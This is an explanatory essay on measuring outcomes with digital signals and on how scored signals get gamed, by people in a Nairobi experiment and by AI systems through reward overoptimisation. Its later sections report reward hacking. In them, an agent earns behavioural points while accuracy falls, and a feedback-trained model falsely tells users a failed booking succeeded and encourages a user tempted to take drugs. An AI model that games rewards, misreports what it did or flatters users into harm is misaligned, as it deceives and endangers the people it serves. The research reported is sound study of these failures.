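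The researchers also point out that the programme's effects were small, and that phone data may work better for larger ones. In an earlier trial in Kenya, much bigger transfers raised food security by 0.26 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.09, even that gain would have appeared in the phone-based estimates as only about 0.023, just inside the margin of error. Larger effects would help mainly if they also changed phone use more distinctly, or if the models became more accurate.

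To address this, Aiken and colleagues trained models on changes in each person's phone use instead of levels, but the models still explained at most 3.6 per cent of the variance in any outcome. Using only the two weeks after the first payment did not help, and neither did using only the northern region of Savanes, where the surveys had found larger effects.

The journal version, *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), adds a more favourable result. When the researchers combined the predictions with survey answers collected after the payments, the estimated effects were similar to those from the surveys. Pettersson and colleagues describe one way to combine them, called prediction-powered inference, which averages the predictions for everyone and then subtracts the average error among the people interviewed. This can make a survey more precise,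 but the improvement depends on how good the predictions are. With a model that explains 2.6 per cent of the variance, it is equivalent to at most about 250 interviews beyond the 9,511. The World Bank, which encourages governments to use phone data to decide who should receive aid, also describes such data as a complement to household surveys.

### Houses seen from above

Satellite images have done better, at least for wealth. *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning* (Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro, 2021) studied a trial in 653 Kenyan villages, where GiveDirectly gave poor households $1,000 each, about three quarters of what such a household spends in a year. An image model outlined every building in the area. Buildings covered an extra 7.9 square metres per transfer in places where households had received the money.

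The researchers then converted floor area into wealth. Surveyed households that had not received the money had roughly 1.9 square metres more building for each extra $100 of assets. Dividing 7.9 square metres by this rate gives a gain of $425 in assets, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The survey had found a gain of $556. The satellite estimate was much less precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $61 to $788, compared with $485 to $626 for the survey. The images appear to date from late 2019, more than two years after the last interviews, so the two figures need not match exactly.

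Measuring the buildings cost less than a cent per household, while surveys typically cost between $18 and $300. The method still needs a survey to establish how building size relates to wealth, and here the researchers used the trial's own survey. Huang and colleagues argue that an existing survey of similar households could be used instead, and they found a similar relation among nearby households that had not qualified for the money.

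Two other satellite signals would have misled an evaluator. Night lights, which economists often use to track national income, showed no effect, although recipients ate better and owned more. The area under tin roofs showed an effect about twice as large as the survey found. Only households with thatched roofs had qualified for the programme, and Huang and colleagues think some recipients took this as a hint to spend the money on a new roof. Treated households had more tin roofing than untreated households of the same wealth. A model that uses everything in an image could pick up such a signal without anyone noticing, so the researchers preferred a model they could interpret.

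Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, develop the mathematics behind this kind of conversion. In its simplest form,

effect on outcome = effect on signal / change in signal per unit of outcome.

A trial provides the top of the fraction, and other data provide the bottom. The main condition is that the signal relates to the outcome in the same way in both. Building size plausibly meets this condition, but tin roofs do not. Half of the papers in leading economics journals that used sensed outcomes between 2015 and 2024 instead trained a model to predict the outcome and compared average predictions, as Aiken and colleagues did. Rambachan and colleagues show that this method biases the estimate towards zero. In a trial that paid Indian farmers not to burn crop waste, they calculate that it understated the programme's success by 47 per cent.

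Dividing an estimate by the correlation cannot make up for a weak signal, because it enlarges the noise too. For food security in Togo, dividing the estimate of 0.005 by the correlation of 0.09 gives 0.056, close to the survey estimate of 0.064. But the margin of error grows to about ±0.28, so the corrected figure is compatible with anything from serious harm to a very large benefit.

Satellites have also given plausible results for a programme that nobody randomised. Ratledge and colleagues used them to estimate how the expansion of Uganda's electricity grid affected household wealth. Aiken and colleagues report that the results were in a similar range to estimates from household surveys alone, which compared changes over time in places with and without new power lines. To avoid shrinkage, Ratledge and colleagues trained their model with a penalty for being wrong on average about any fifth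 of the wealth distribution. But a new power line can brighten a village before it makes anyone richer, so night lights could mislead in a study like this in the same way as tin roofs.

These studies differ from the one in Togo in ways that make change easier to detect by satellite. The Kenyan transfer was about 14 times as large as the total paid in Togo, and it arrived all at once, so a family could build with it. Both satellite studies measured wealth, which accumulates and leaves physical traces, whereas the gains in Togo were in meals and peace of mind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot evaluate a programme that leaves buildings unchanged, such as better teaching. It also could not detect whether the student nurse sleeps, because her sleep does not change how her house looks from above.

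### Predicting effects that take years

Some benefits and harms appear long after a trial has ended. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the surrogate index in 2019 to estimate such effects from many short-term measurements. Suppose the video service tests a new ranking for two weeks and wants to predict its effect on users' life satisfaction a year later. Among earlier users whom the service followed for a year, each extra hour of sleep a week predicted 0.10 points more life satisfaction, and each extra evening with friends predicted 0.20 points more. In the trial, the new ranking adds half an hour of sleep a week but takes away a tenth of an evening with friends. The index therefore predicts a gain of 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 points.

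*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions for this estimate to be right. The service must assign the ranking at random, and the link between early signals and later satisfaction must be the same in the trial as among the earlier users. The most demanding condition, surrogacy, is that among users with the same background and early signals, knowing who had the new ranking gives no further information about their satisfaction a year later.

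Surrogacy fails if the ranking affects people in a way that the early signals do not capture, for instance by slowly making them more fearful of strangers. One of the better arguments for dense sensing is that extra signals make this failure less likely. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the more short-term outcomes the index includes, the more of the long-term effect is likely to pass through them.

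Surrogacy can also fail because something unmeasured affects both the early signals and the later outcome. People with a lot of free time may watch more videos and keep their subscriptions for longer. In past data, heavy viewing would then predict staying subscribed, even if the viewing itself gradually led people to cancel. A ranking that increases viewing would then raise the index while reducing the number of people who stay subscribed, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Adding more measures of viewing would not fix this, though measuring free time might.

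A surrogate is supposed to come between the programme and the outcome, as sleep might come between a new ranking and next year's life satisfaction. Many wellbeing sensors also fit the method poorly because they measure signals, such as a racing pulse, that are more often a result of how someone feels. Rambachan and colleagues prove that treating such a signal as a surrogate biases the estimated effect towards zero.

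Companies have tested surrogate indices on their own records, with fairly good results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict effects on day 63. The conclusions matched those from directly measured effects about 95 per cent of the time, though high agreement is easier to reach if most changes make no clear difference. Of the changes that had a clear benefit on day 63, the index identified only 79 per cent in one analysis and 65 per cent in another. The index also used early values of the same measure it was predicting. The test therefore shows that two weeks of a measure can predict nine weeks of it, but not whether one kind of measure can stand in for another.

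*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a longer period. With more than one month of data, a surrogate index gave estimates of an intervention's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. When the researchers used short-term revenue directly to decide which customers should get the intervention, they did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Weighting early signals by what they had predicted in the past evidently worked better than maximising them.

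The outcome in that study was revenue, which a company records for every customer. To build an index for life satisfaction, someone would have to measure the early signals in thousands of people, ask them a year or more later how their lives were going, and repeat this when the relation between the signals and the answers changed.

Once a company has an index for evaluation, it may also use it to choose which changes to keep. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes how firms choose a single metric, often based on surrogates, to decide whether a tested change has succeeded. A firm that tests hundreds of changes and keeps the highest-scoring ones has made the metric a target, so it will tend to keep changes whose benefits the index overestimated, an effect called regressional Goodhart.

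## What people do when they are paid according to sensed behaviour

The volunteers in the validation studies had nothing to gain from being recorded as cheerful or well rested. When money depends on a reading, some people will try to change it. The most direct evidence on how they do this, and how much harm it does, comes from an experiment in Nairobi. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*) recorded the phone use of 1,557 adults and paid them according to the records.

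The experiment imitated the lending apps that were then popular in Kenya, where about 27 per cent of adults had a loan from one. These apps use a customer's phone records to decide how much to lend. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people to use their phones as, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person would. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) lists depression scores among the possible targets, but the researchers did not use them, so nobody was paid for seeming happy. A wellbeing score based on phone records would still use many of the same signals.

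### The price of faking a signal

The researchers' app collected more than 1,000 measures of each person's phone use, covering calls, texts, apps, location and battery level. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment, and the app recorded their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the researchers picked one behaviour at random for each participant and paid for changes in it at a random rate. One participant might earn 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call she received, up to 250 shillings, while another lost a few shillings for each call. The researchers used the size of the response to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

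Texts were the easiest to change. By the researchers' estimates, one cent per text leads people to send about 29 extra texts a week, and one cent per call leads them to make about two extra calls. Received texts were nearly as easy to increase as sent ones, presumably because friends reply. Increasing the number of different people who texted a participant was much harder. A reward of one cent for each such person would add about one person for every six participants.

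Björkegren and colleagues also found that complex behaviours were harder to fake than simple ones. Participants could easily send more texts, for example, but they hardly changed how much their texting varied from one weekday to the next. They could have raised that variation by sending all their texts on a Monday, so they probably didn't understand what to do. An AI model could explain it to them, so complexity may not protect a measure for long.

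Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to fake found it about twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology found it 9 per cent easier than others did.

### Choosing weights that allow for faking

The researchers used these costs to design scoring rules. Each rule is linear, which means that it multiplies every signal by a weight and adds the results to a fixed amount. They assume that the cost of faking rises with the square of the change, so moving signal k by s units costs

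c_k × s² / (2γ),

where c_k is how hard the signal is to fake and γ is how good the person is at faking. If the rule pays β_k for each unit of the signal, she stops when another unit would cost her as much as it earns:

s = γ × β_k / c_k.

Faking therefore adds β_k × s, or γβ_k²/c_k, to her score. If the weight doubles, she fakes twice as many units and each unit adds twice as much, so the false gain quadruples. In Nairobi, behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as this model assumes, although people responded less to deductions than to bonuses.

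A standard method chooses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. The researchers' "strategy-robust" method instead chooses the weights that will be most accurate after people respond to them. It minimises the average of

(y − α − Σ β_k(x_k + γβ_k/c_k))²,

where y is the right payment for a person, α is the fixed amount and x_k is the natural level of signal k.

Suppose a health insurer wants to give larger refunds to customers who are doing well. It has two signals, cheerful words in messages and regular sleep. They are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 across customers. Before any money depends on them, the right refund is a fixed amount plus $5 for each unit of cheerful words and $4 for each unit of regular sleep. Cheerful words predict the right refund better, but they are easier to fake (c = 1, compared with 4 for sleep). Half the customers never fake anything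 (γ = 0), and the other half are good at it (γ = 2).

An insurer that uses the standard weights of 5 and 4 would pay everyone correctly if nobody faked. But each faker adds 10 units of cheerful words, perhaps by pasting the same happy phrases into every message, and 2 units of regular sleep, which raises her refund by $50 + $8 = $58. The strategy-robust weights are 1 for cheerful words and 2 for sleep, so the more predictive signal gets the smaller weight. Each faker then fakes less and gains only $4, and the insurer can lower the fixed amount by $2 to correct for the average gain.

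The table compares four rules. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Rule | Weight on cheerful words | Weight on regular sleep | Typical error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same refund for everyone | 0 | 0 | $6.40 |
| Standard weights | 5 | 4 | $41.01 |
| Best rule using sleep alone | 0 | 2.4 | $5.44 |
| Strategy-robust weights | 1 | 2 | $4.90 |

With the standard weights, the insurer does far worse than if it had measured nothing. But it also loses something by ignoring cheerful words altogether, which fits Holmström's result that an informative signal has some value. In simulations based on their Nairobi data, Björkegren and colleagues also found that dropping the most easily faked behaviours did worse than giving them less weight.

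### Paying people to look rich

In the last weeks of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as a high earner or as having another characteristic. It classified some participants with a standard rule and others with a strategy-robust one. The researchers also randomly chose which participants saw only the offer and which also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn.

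The standard rule came from LASSO, a common method that shrinks weights and drops the least useful signals. For income, it added 0.63 shillings for each call a participant made, subtracted 0.40 for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received. The strategy-robust rule added 0.54 shillings for each call and deducted only 0.11 for each text sent. It dropped the addition for texts received, but deducted 0.12 shillings for each text sent or received in the evening.

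Participants who did not know the formula were poor at guessing it. Across all the challenges, only 38.5 per cent of their estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid, compared with 75.4 per cent among participants who saw the formula. The next table shows the typical gap between what the rules paid people and what they should have paid, averaged over all the characteristics.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
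|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. The disclosed strategy-robust rule had an error 9.3 per cent higher than the secret standard rule. This comparison slightly favours the new method, because disclosure raised the strategy-robust rule's own error by 11 per cent. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported about 8 per cent instead of 9.3.

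The advantage of the strategy-robust rule is statistically reliable across all the characteristics together, but for income alone it could easily be due to chance. The advantage may also be larger than usual, since the researchers acknowledge in the online appendix that they chose characteristics partly because the two methods gave different rules for them. This favours cases where faking matters.

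The method was better at avoiding easily faked rules than at predicting how much error faking would cause. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the disclosed strategy-robust rule was close to the actual $4.13. So a developer may not need to know the exact costs of changing each behaviour. The researchers also asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for money. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations, rules based on them still did much better than standard rules for income and about as well for intelligence.

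### Good fakers and bad ones

The insurer's trouble comes from differences in γ between its customers. If every customer had a γ of 1, the standard weights would add $29 to every refund, and the insurer could subtract $29 from each one to pay the right amount. Customers would still waste effort on faking, but it would not make the score less accurate.

When people differ in their ability to fake, a high score may come from a happy customer or a skilled faker. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) separate a person's "natural action" (what she would do if nobody were judging her) from her "gaming ability". They show that as the reward for a high score grows, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Gaming ability can include willingness to game as well as skill at it, so an honest customer scores lower than an equally happy but less scrupulous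 one.

The harm also depends on who fakes the signals. If people who are doing well have more energy for it, then faking is a sign of wellbeing, and the strategy-robust method may give easily faked signals more weight. If people who are short of money try hardest, many of those who most need help will score too well. The Nairobi experiment doesn't show which is more likely for wellbeing, because it did not reward people for seeming well.

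In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik explain why refitting a rule to new data is not the best response to faking. Suppose the right weight on a signal is 1 when nobody fakes. Once people start faking, the firm refits the weight and lowers it, people fake less, and the firm refits it again. The weight may settle at 0.7, where refitting no longer changes it. Frankel and Kartik prove that the firm would do better with a lower weight, such as 0.6, because people would fake less and the signal would become more informative. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error falls from about 30 per cent of the variance to 27 per cent.

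The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once people fake less, the weight that best fits the data is about 0.75, and a firm that adopts it will lose the benefit of the lower one. Competition makes this worse, since a bank that deliberately underuses its data will lose out to banks that don't. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies an arrangement in which a separate body combines the signals into a score and the decision-maker sees only that score. The decision-maker can be better off this way than with all the data, because it cannot later put more weight on the signals that people are faking.

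Repeatedly refitting the rule to people's new behaviour may also never produce a stable rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three signals in which faking matters a lot. The first standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 once people responded. The second, fitted to the new behaviour, had an error of 1.9 before people responded to it and 1,491 after. The third was about as bad as the first, and the rules were still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. The strategy-robust rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded. Every standard rule looked accurate on the latest data, so it would have passed a validation study just before it failed.

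In simulations based on the Nairobi data, refitting did less harm. It nearly matched the strategy-robust method after about four rounds and then got worse. For income the decline was small, but for intelligence the rule eventually did worse than if nobody had refitted it.

### When more signals help

Sensors have a clear advantage over questions, because giving a false answer takes almost no effort. According to the 2020 version of Björkegren and colleagues' paper, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) studied what happened in Indonesia when a census used to decide who gets aid added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a later survey, people reported 16 per cent fewer of them, apparently to seem poorer. The title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper, *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, suggests that this was not their overall conclusion. Still, it is much easier to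 leave a television off a form than to hide it from someone who visits the house. Phone signals fall in between, since sending 29 texts takes a little effort.

The formula for the false gain also suggests that using many signals helps. Suppose the insurer replaces its one measure of cheerfulness, which had a weight of 5, with five equally good measures that each have a weight of 1. If a customer must fake each one separately, and each is as hard to fake as the original, she will add 2 units to each and gain $10, compared with $50 under the single measure. As with averaging, the protection is lost if one trick moves every signal. If pasted phrases raised all five measures at once, she would still gain $50.

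One online survey worker suggested calling a friend and leaving the line open all day. This trick would raise total talk time, average call length and the variation in both, which might look like separate signals in a model. The strategy-robust method can allow for such links between signals by giving less weight to those that people can easily fake together. In Nairobi, however, the researchers could not measure most of the links precisely and assumed they were zero. Their rules also used at most three signals each, so the experiment did not test how a score based on hundreds of signals would hold up.

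Standard methods of choosing weights don't account for how easy each signal is to fake. In Nairobi, for example, average battery level was among the best predictors of income or intelligence, but it was easy to change. LASSO tends to keep the most predictive signals when a developer uses it to shorten a long list. In the insurer's case, it would drop sleep before cheerful words, and the score would then depend only on the words, which are easier to fake. A company that adds forty sensors and then trims the list this way could end up with a worse target than sleep alone.

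Extra signals can also help dishonest officials. Niehaus and colleagues (2013, cited in the 2020 version of Björkegren and colleagues' paper) found that using more indicators of poverty can worsen the targeting of aid when officials are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. If a programme is only for families without a motorbike, an inspector can easily spot an enrolled family that owns one. If eligibility depends on a weighted sum of thirty indicators, the inspector must check all thirty and calculate the sum. Passive sensing removes some opportunities for fraud, because no official has to enter the readings. But an official could still register the wrong person's phone, and this would be hard to detect from the score.

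Frankel and Kartik also show that when new observers see people's actions, existing observers may learn less from those actions. A woman may have no reason to fake her sleep readings for a clinic that uses them only to treat her. If her insurer and her employer start using them too, she has two reasons to fake them, and the clinic gets worse data even though it has not changed anything.

### Keeping the formula secret

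Companies commonly keep their scoring rules secret and refit them from time to time. Secrecy worked fairly well in Nairobi, where people who did not know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But the experiment gave them little chance to learn. The researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge for a characteristic whose formula that person had already seen, and the final phase lasted only a couple of months. People whose pay or insurance depended on a score would have years to experiment and share what they learned.

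Secret rules can also fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a swindler who studied a phone-based lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he had worked out the rule, he took $30,000 from the lender in one day. Disclosing a rule also carries risks. The 2020 version of the paper cites Camacho and Conover (2011), who reported that local officials in Colombia manipulated eligibility for a welfare programme after they learned the formula. The manipulation corresponded to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

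Secrecy makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for a mistake. Suppose the student nurse works a month of night shifts and her insurer's model treats her irregular sleep as a sign of poor wellbeing. If the formula is secret, she can't tell whether her sleep lowered her refund, so she doesn't know that she needs to explain the night shifts. European Union law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, which limits how much they can hide.

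CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), Columbia University's summary of the project, calls the trade-off between transparency and performance small in this setting. A 9 per cent increase in error is small next to 23 per cent. But phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in participants' income, so a rule based on it would have an error just 1.5 per cent smaller than paying everyone the same. A 9 per cent increase would be several times larger than that benefit. In the St Louis study, phone data and recent ratings together reduced the error in predicting people's negative feelings by about 6 per cent compared with using their own averages, and a 9 per cent increase would cancel that gain too.

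*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) argues that publishing an algorithm can benefit the decision-maker even if it does not reduce gaming. In its model, some features only correlate with the quality the decision-maker wants, while others cause it. Publishing the algorithm has an effect similar to giving the correlated features less weight. People then compete harder on the causal features, where those who have the quality are at an advantage.

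This matters for wellbeing because some ways of raising a score, such as sleeping regularly, may also make a person feel better. Frankel and Kartik's model treats all effort to raise a score as pure gaming, and so does the insurer example. If regular sleep does help, the insurer should give it more weight than the calculation does, and has a reason to tell customers that sleep counts.

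## What AI systems do when trained on several signals at once

In Nairobi, each faked text took a little effort, and people who had not seen the scoring formula were bad at guessing it. Neither of these limits an AI system in training. The system produces a huge number of answers, a reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can therefore lead to answers that exploit a weakness in the score that nobody has noticed.

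Developers usually build a reward model from comparisons. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer they pick. To see when its scores stop matching people's judgement, researchers would have to keep asking people to compare answers throughout training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

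The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

gold score = d(α − βd)

when the optimiser writes many answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, gave a similar rise and fall with log d in place of the second d.

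Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed error cannot explain the fall in the gold score, since it would only make that score rise more slowly than the proxy score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters instead of the original 6 billion. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. As with the minimum that Marklund and colleagues derived, extra pulse readings do not count towards M.

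### Several judges of the same answer

If one reward model has weaknesses, a developer can train several and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They tried averaging the five scores, using only the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. To imitate disagreement between human judges, they also ran the experiment with a quarter of the comparisons mislabelled.

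When the optimiser chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, combining scores raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent with incorrect ones. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented the gold score from falling, but averaging did not when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the benefit of training.

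Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with comparisons made by people. The task was summarising Reddit posts. When a single reward model chose the summaries, a larger reward model preferred them to the original system's 85.3 per cent of the time. Using five reward models helped more when they had less in common. The figure rose to 87.3 per cent when all five were built on the same underlying language model, and to 90 per cent when the researchers trained each underlying model separately.

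Even the more varied groups of reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the training data. Summaries doubled in length. A system trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All five reward models gave these changes higher scores, so a penalty for disagreement between them would not have prevented the changes.

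The two studies differ partly because of their labels. Coste and colleagues mislabelled comparisons at random, so the five models had no consistent mistake to learn. People's preferences have consistent tendencies, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, and optimisation can exaggerate these far beyond anything in the data. Questionnaire answers used to train wellbeing sensors are closer to these preferences than to random errors, because people's rating habits are consistent too.

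Scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges each give an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all the judges may be 3 points too generous. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general and calculate how much harm the shared error can do when an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of K candidates. With normally distributed errors of variance v, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. With the variances in the averaging example and 1,000 candidates, this limit is 7.7 points for one signal, 2.0 for a hundred and 1.9 for infinitely many. With a million candidates, the limit for infinitely many signals rises to 2.6. To detect a shared error, Afrin and Shihab recommend outside checks that work in different ways, such as a program that verifies answers exactly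 and a judge that was not used in training.

### When a penalty for change fails

Developers usually use KL divergence to penalize a model for moving away from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare.

Suppose a system gives an ordinary answer nearly every time, but with probability 10/t it gives one that the reward model overrates by at least t points. This raises its average score by at least about 10 points, whatever t is. The penalty depends on how rarely the original system gave such answers. The table compares a heavy-tailed case, in which the original system gave an answer overrated by more than t with probability 1/t², with a light-tailed case, in which that probability was e^(−t).

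| Size of error (t) | How often the system now exploits it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 answer in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 answer in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

For comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of 5.9. When errors are heavy-tailed, the system can earn its extra 10 points while barely changing its behaviour, and the answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving the answers.

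The researchers tested two open reward models and found that the models' scores looked light-tailed. That is reassuring about those models, but they think the errors are probably not independent of quality, so the favourable theorem may not apply.

Averaging many signals protects poorly against heavy-tailed errors. If one signal in a hundred has such errors, averaging divides them by a hundred, but an optimiser can search for an error a hundred times as large. Capping each signal works better, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. A count of cheerful messages would need a cap because it has no upper limit, unlike a rating from 1 to 7.

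### Rewards for different things

The reward models in an ensemble are all meant to measure the same quality, whereas a wellbeing score would more likely combine measures of different things, such as sleep, mood and contact with friends. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), studied combined rewards of this sort. Each component had a level beyond which raising it did harm, and that level depended on how the components were correlated. Safe levels found for each signal separately may therefore be wrong for the combination. Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted the components' weights during training to keep each one from passing its level.

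Some signals also influence training more than others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) examines a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. With several rewards, training tended to exploit those that varied a lot between answers and ignore those that varied little. In translation, for example, a system made its text more readable but neglected whether it matched the original. Suppose a video service rates possible evenings of viewing by adding a mood score to an unrelated life-satisfaction score, and that mood varies by 3 points between evenings while life satisfaction varies by 1. The total would have a correlation of 0.95 with mood and 0.32 with life satisfaction, so training would mostly optimize for mood even though the two scores have equal weight.

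*MO-GRPO* reduces the problem by rescaling the rewards so that they vary equally, which would make both correlations 0.71. That helps if the small differences are real. But one evening of videos may hardly affect life satisfaction, in which case rescaling would mainly amplify noise.

Adding rewards can still correct some failures. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), a paper on computer-generated speech, reports that training on a single reward often raised that reward at the expense of other important qualities. Its remedies include training on a weighted sum of rewards and picking one reward at random for each prompt.

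A weighted sum can reward a system for improving on some signals while it gets worse on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes an AI agent whose reward had five parts: the correctness of its answers, whether it grounded them in evidence, its costs, whether it repeated itself and whether its actions were valid. Training went well until about step 1,302. After that, the four behavioural scores kept improving while accuracy fell, because the agent could earn points for good behaviour without answering correctly.

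For example, suppose accuracy drops from 0.6 to 0.4 while each of the other four scores rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The sum of all five rises from 3.4 to 3.6. If the developer instead multiplied accuracy by the average of the other four, the reward would fall from 0.42 to 0.32. Multiplying is harder to apply to wellbeing, which has no component that a developer can check against a known answer.

### Rubrics with many criteria

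A rubric divides a judgement into a list of specific criteria. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the answer names the likely cause, mentions a particular side effect and advises seeing a doctor. An AI judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. Rubric scoring resembles dense sensing more than any other method tested on AI systems so far, since it replaces one overall score with many detailed ones.

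In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some training runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three much more capable models from different companies checked the results but was not used in training.

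With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose over training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Many of the errors involved criteria with two requirements, where the judge gave credit for meeting only one. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not grow, so reading each criterion more accurately solved much of this problem.

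Training with the strong judge did not make the answers better overall. Panel members preferred the model trained this way on 85.8 per cent of questions when they compared medical answers using the rubric, but they preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they compared answers without the rubric. The next table shows how their ratings changed on a seven-point scale.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
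|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reason is what rubrics usually reward. About 90 per cent of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9 per cent penalised mistakes or unwanted content. It is easy to list facts that a good answer should mention, but much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading or long-winded. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

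No people compared the answers, so the panel may have overvalued brevity. The researchers also did not test whether a more balanced rubric would fix the problem. But the result fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which an optimiser sacrifices whatever the proxy omits. A wellbeing score could easily have the same imbalance, because counting walks, conversations and hours of sleep is simpler than listing the ways a life can go wrong.

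Several teams have proposed remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for exploitable flaws and repairs the rubric before training begins, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and their weights during training as errors appear. Rubric Dropout may discourage reliance on any one criterion, but it cannot add one that nobody wrote. The other two approaches could, if somebody or something notices what is missing.

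### Learning which people to manipulate

In all these experiments the judge stayed the same during training. But a person who uses an AI system every day can change, and the system can contribute to that change. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a system trains on users' approval. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give a thumbs up or down.

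Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave higher ratings if it encouraged them, so the model learned to do so.

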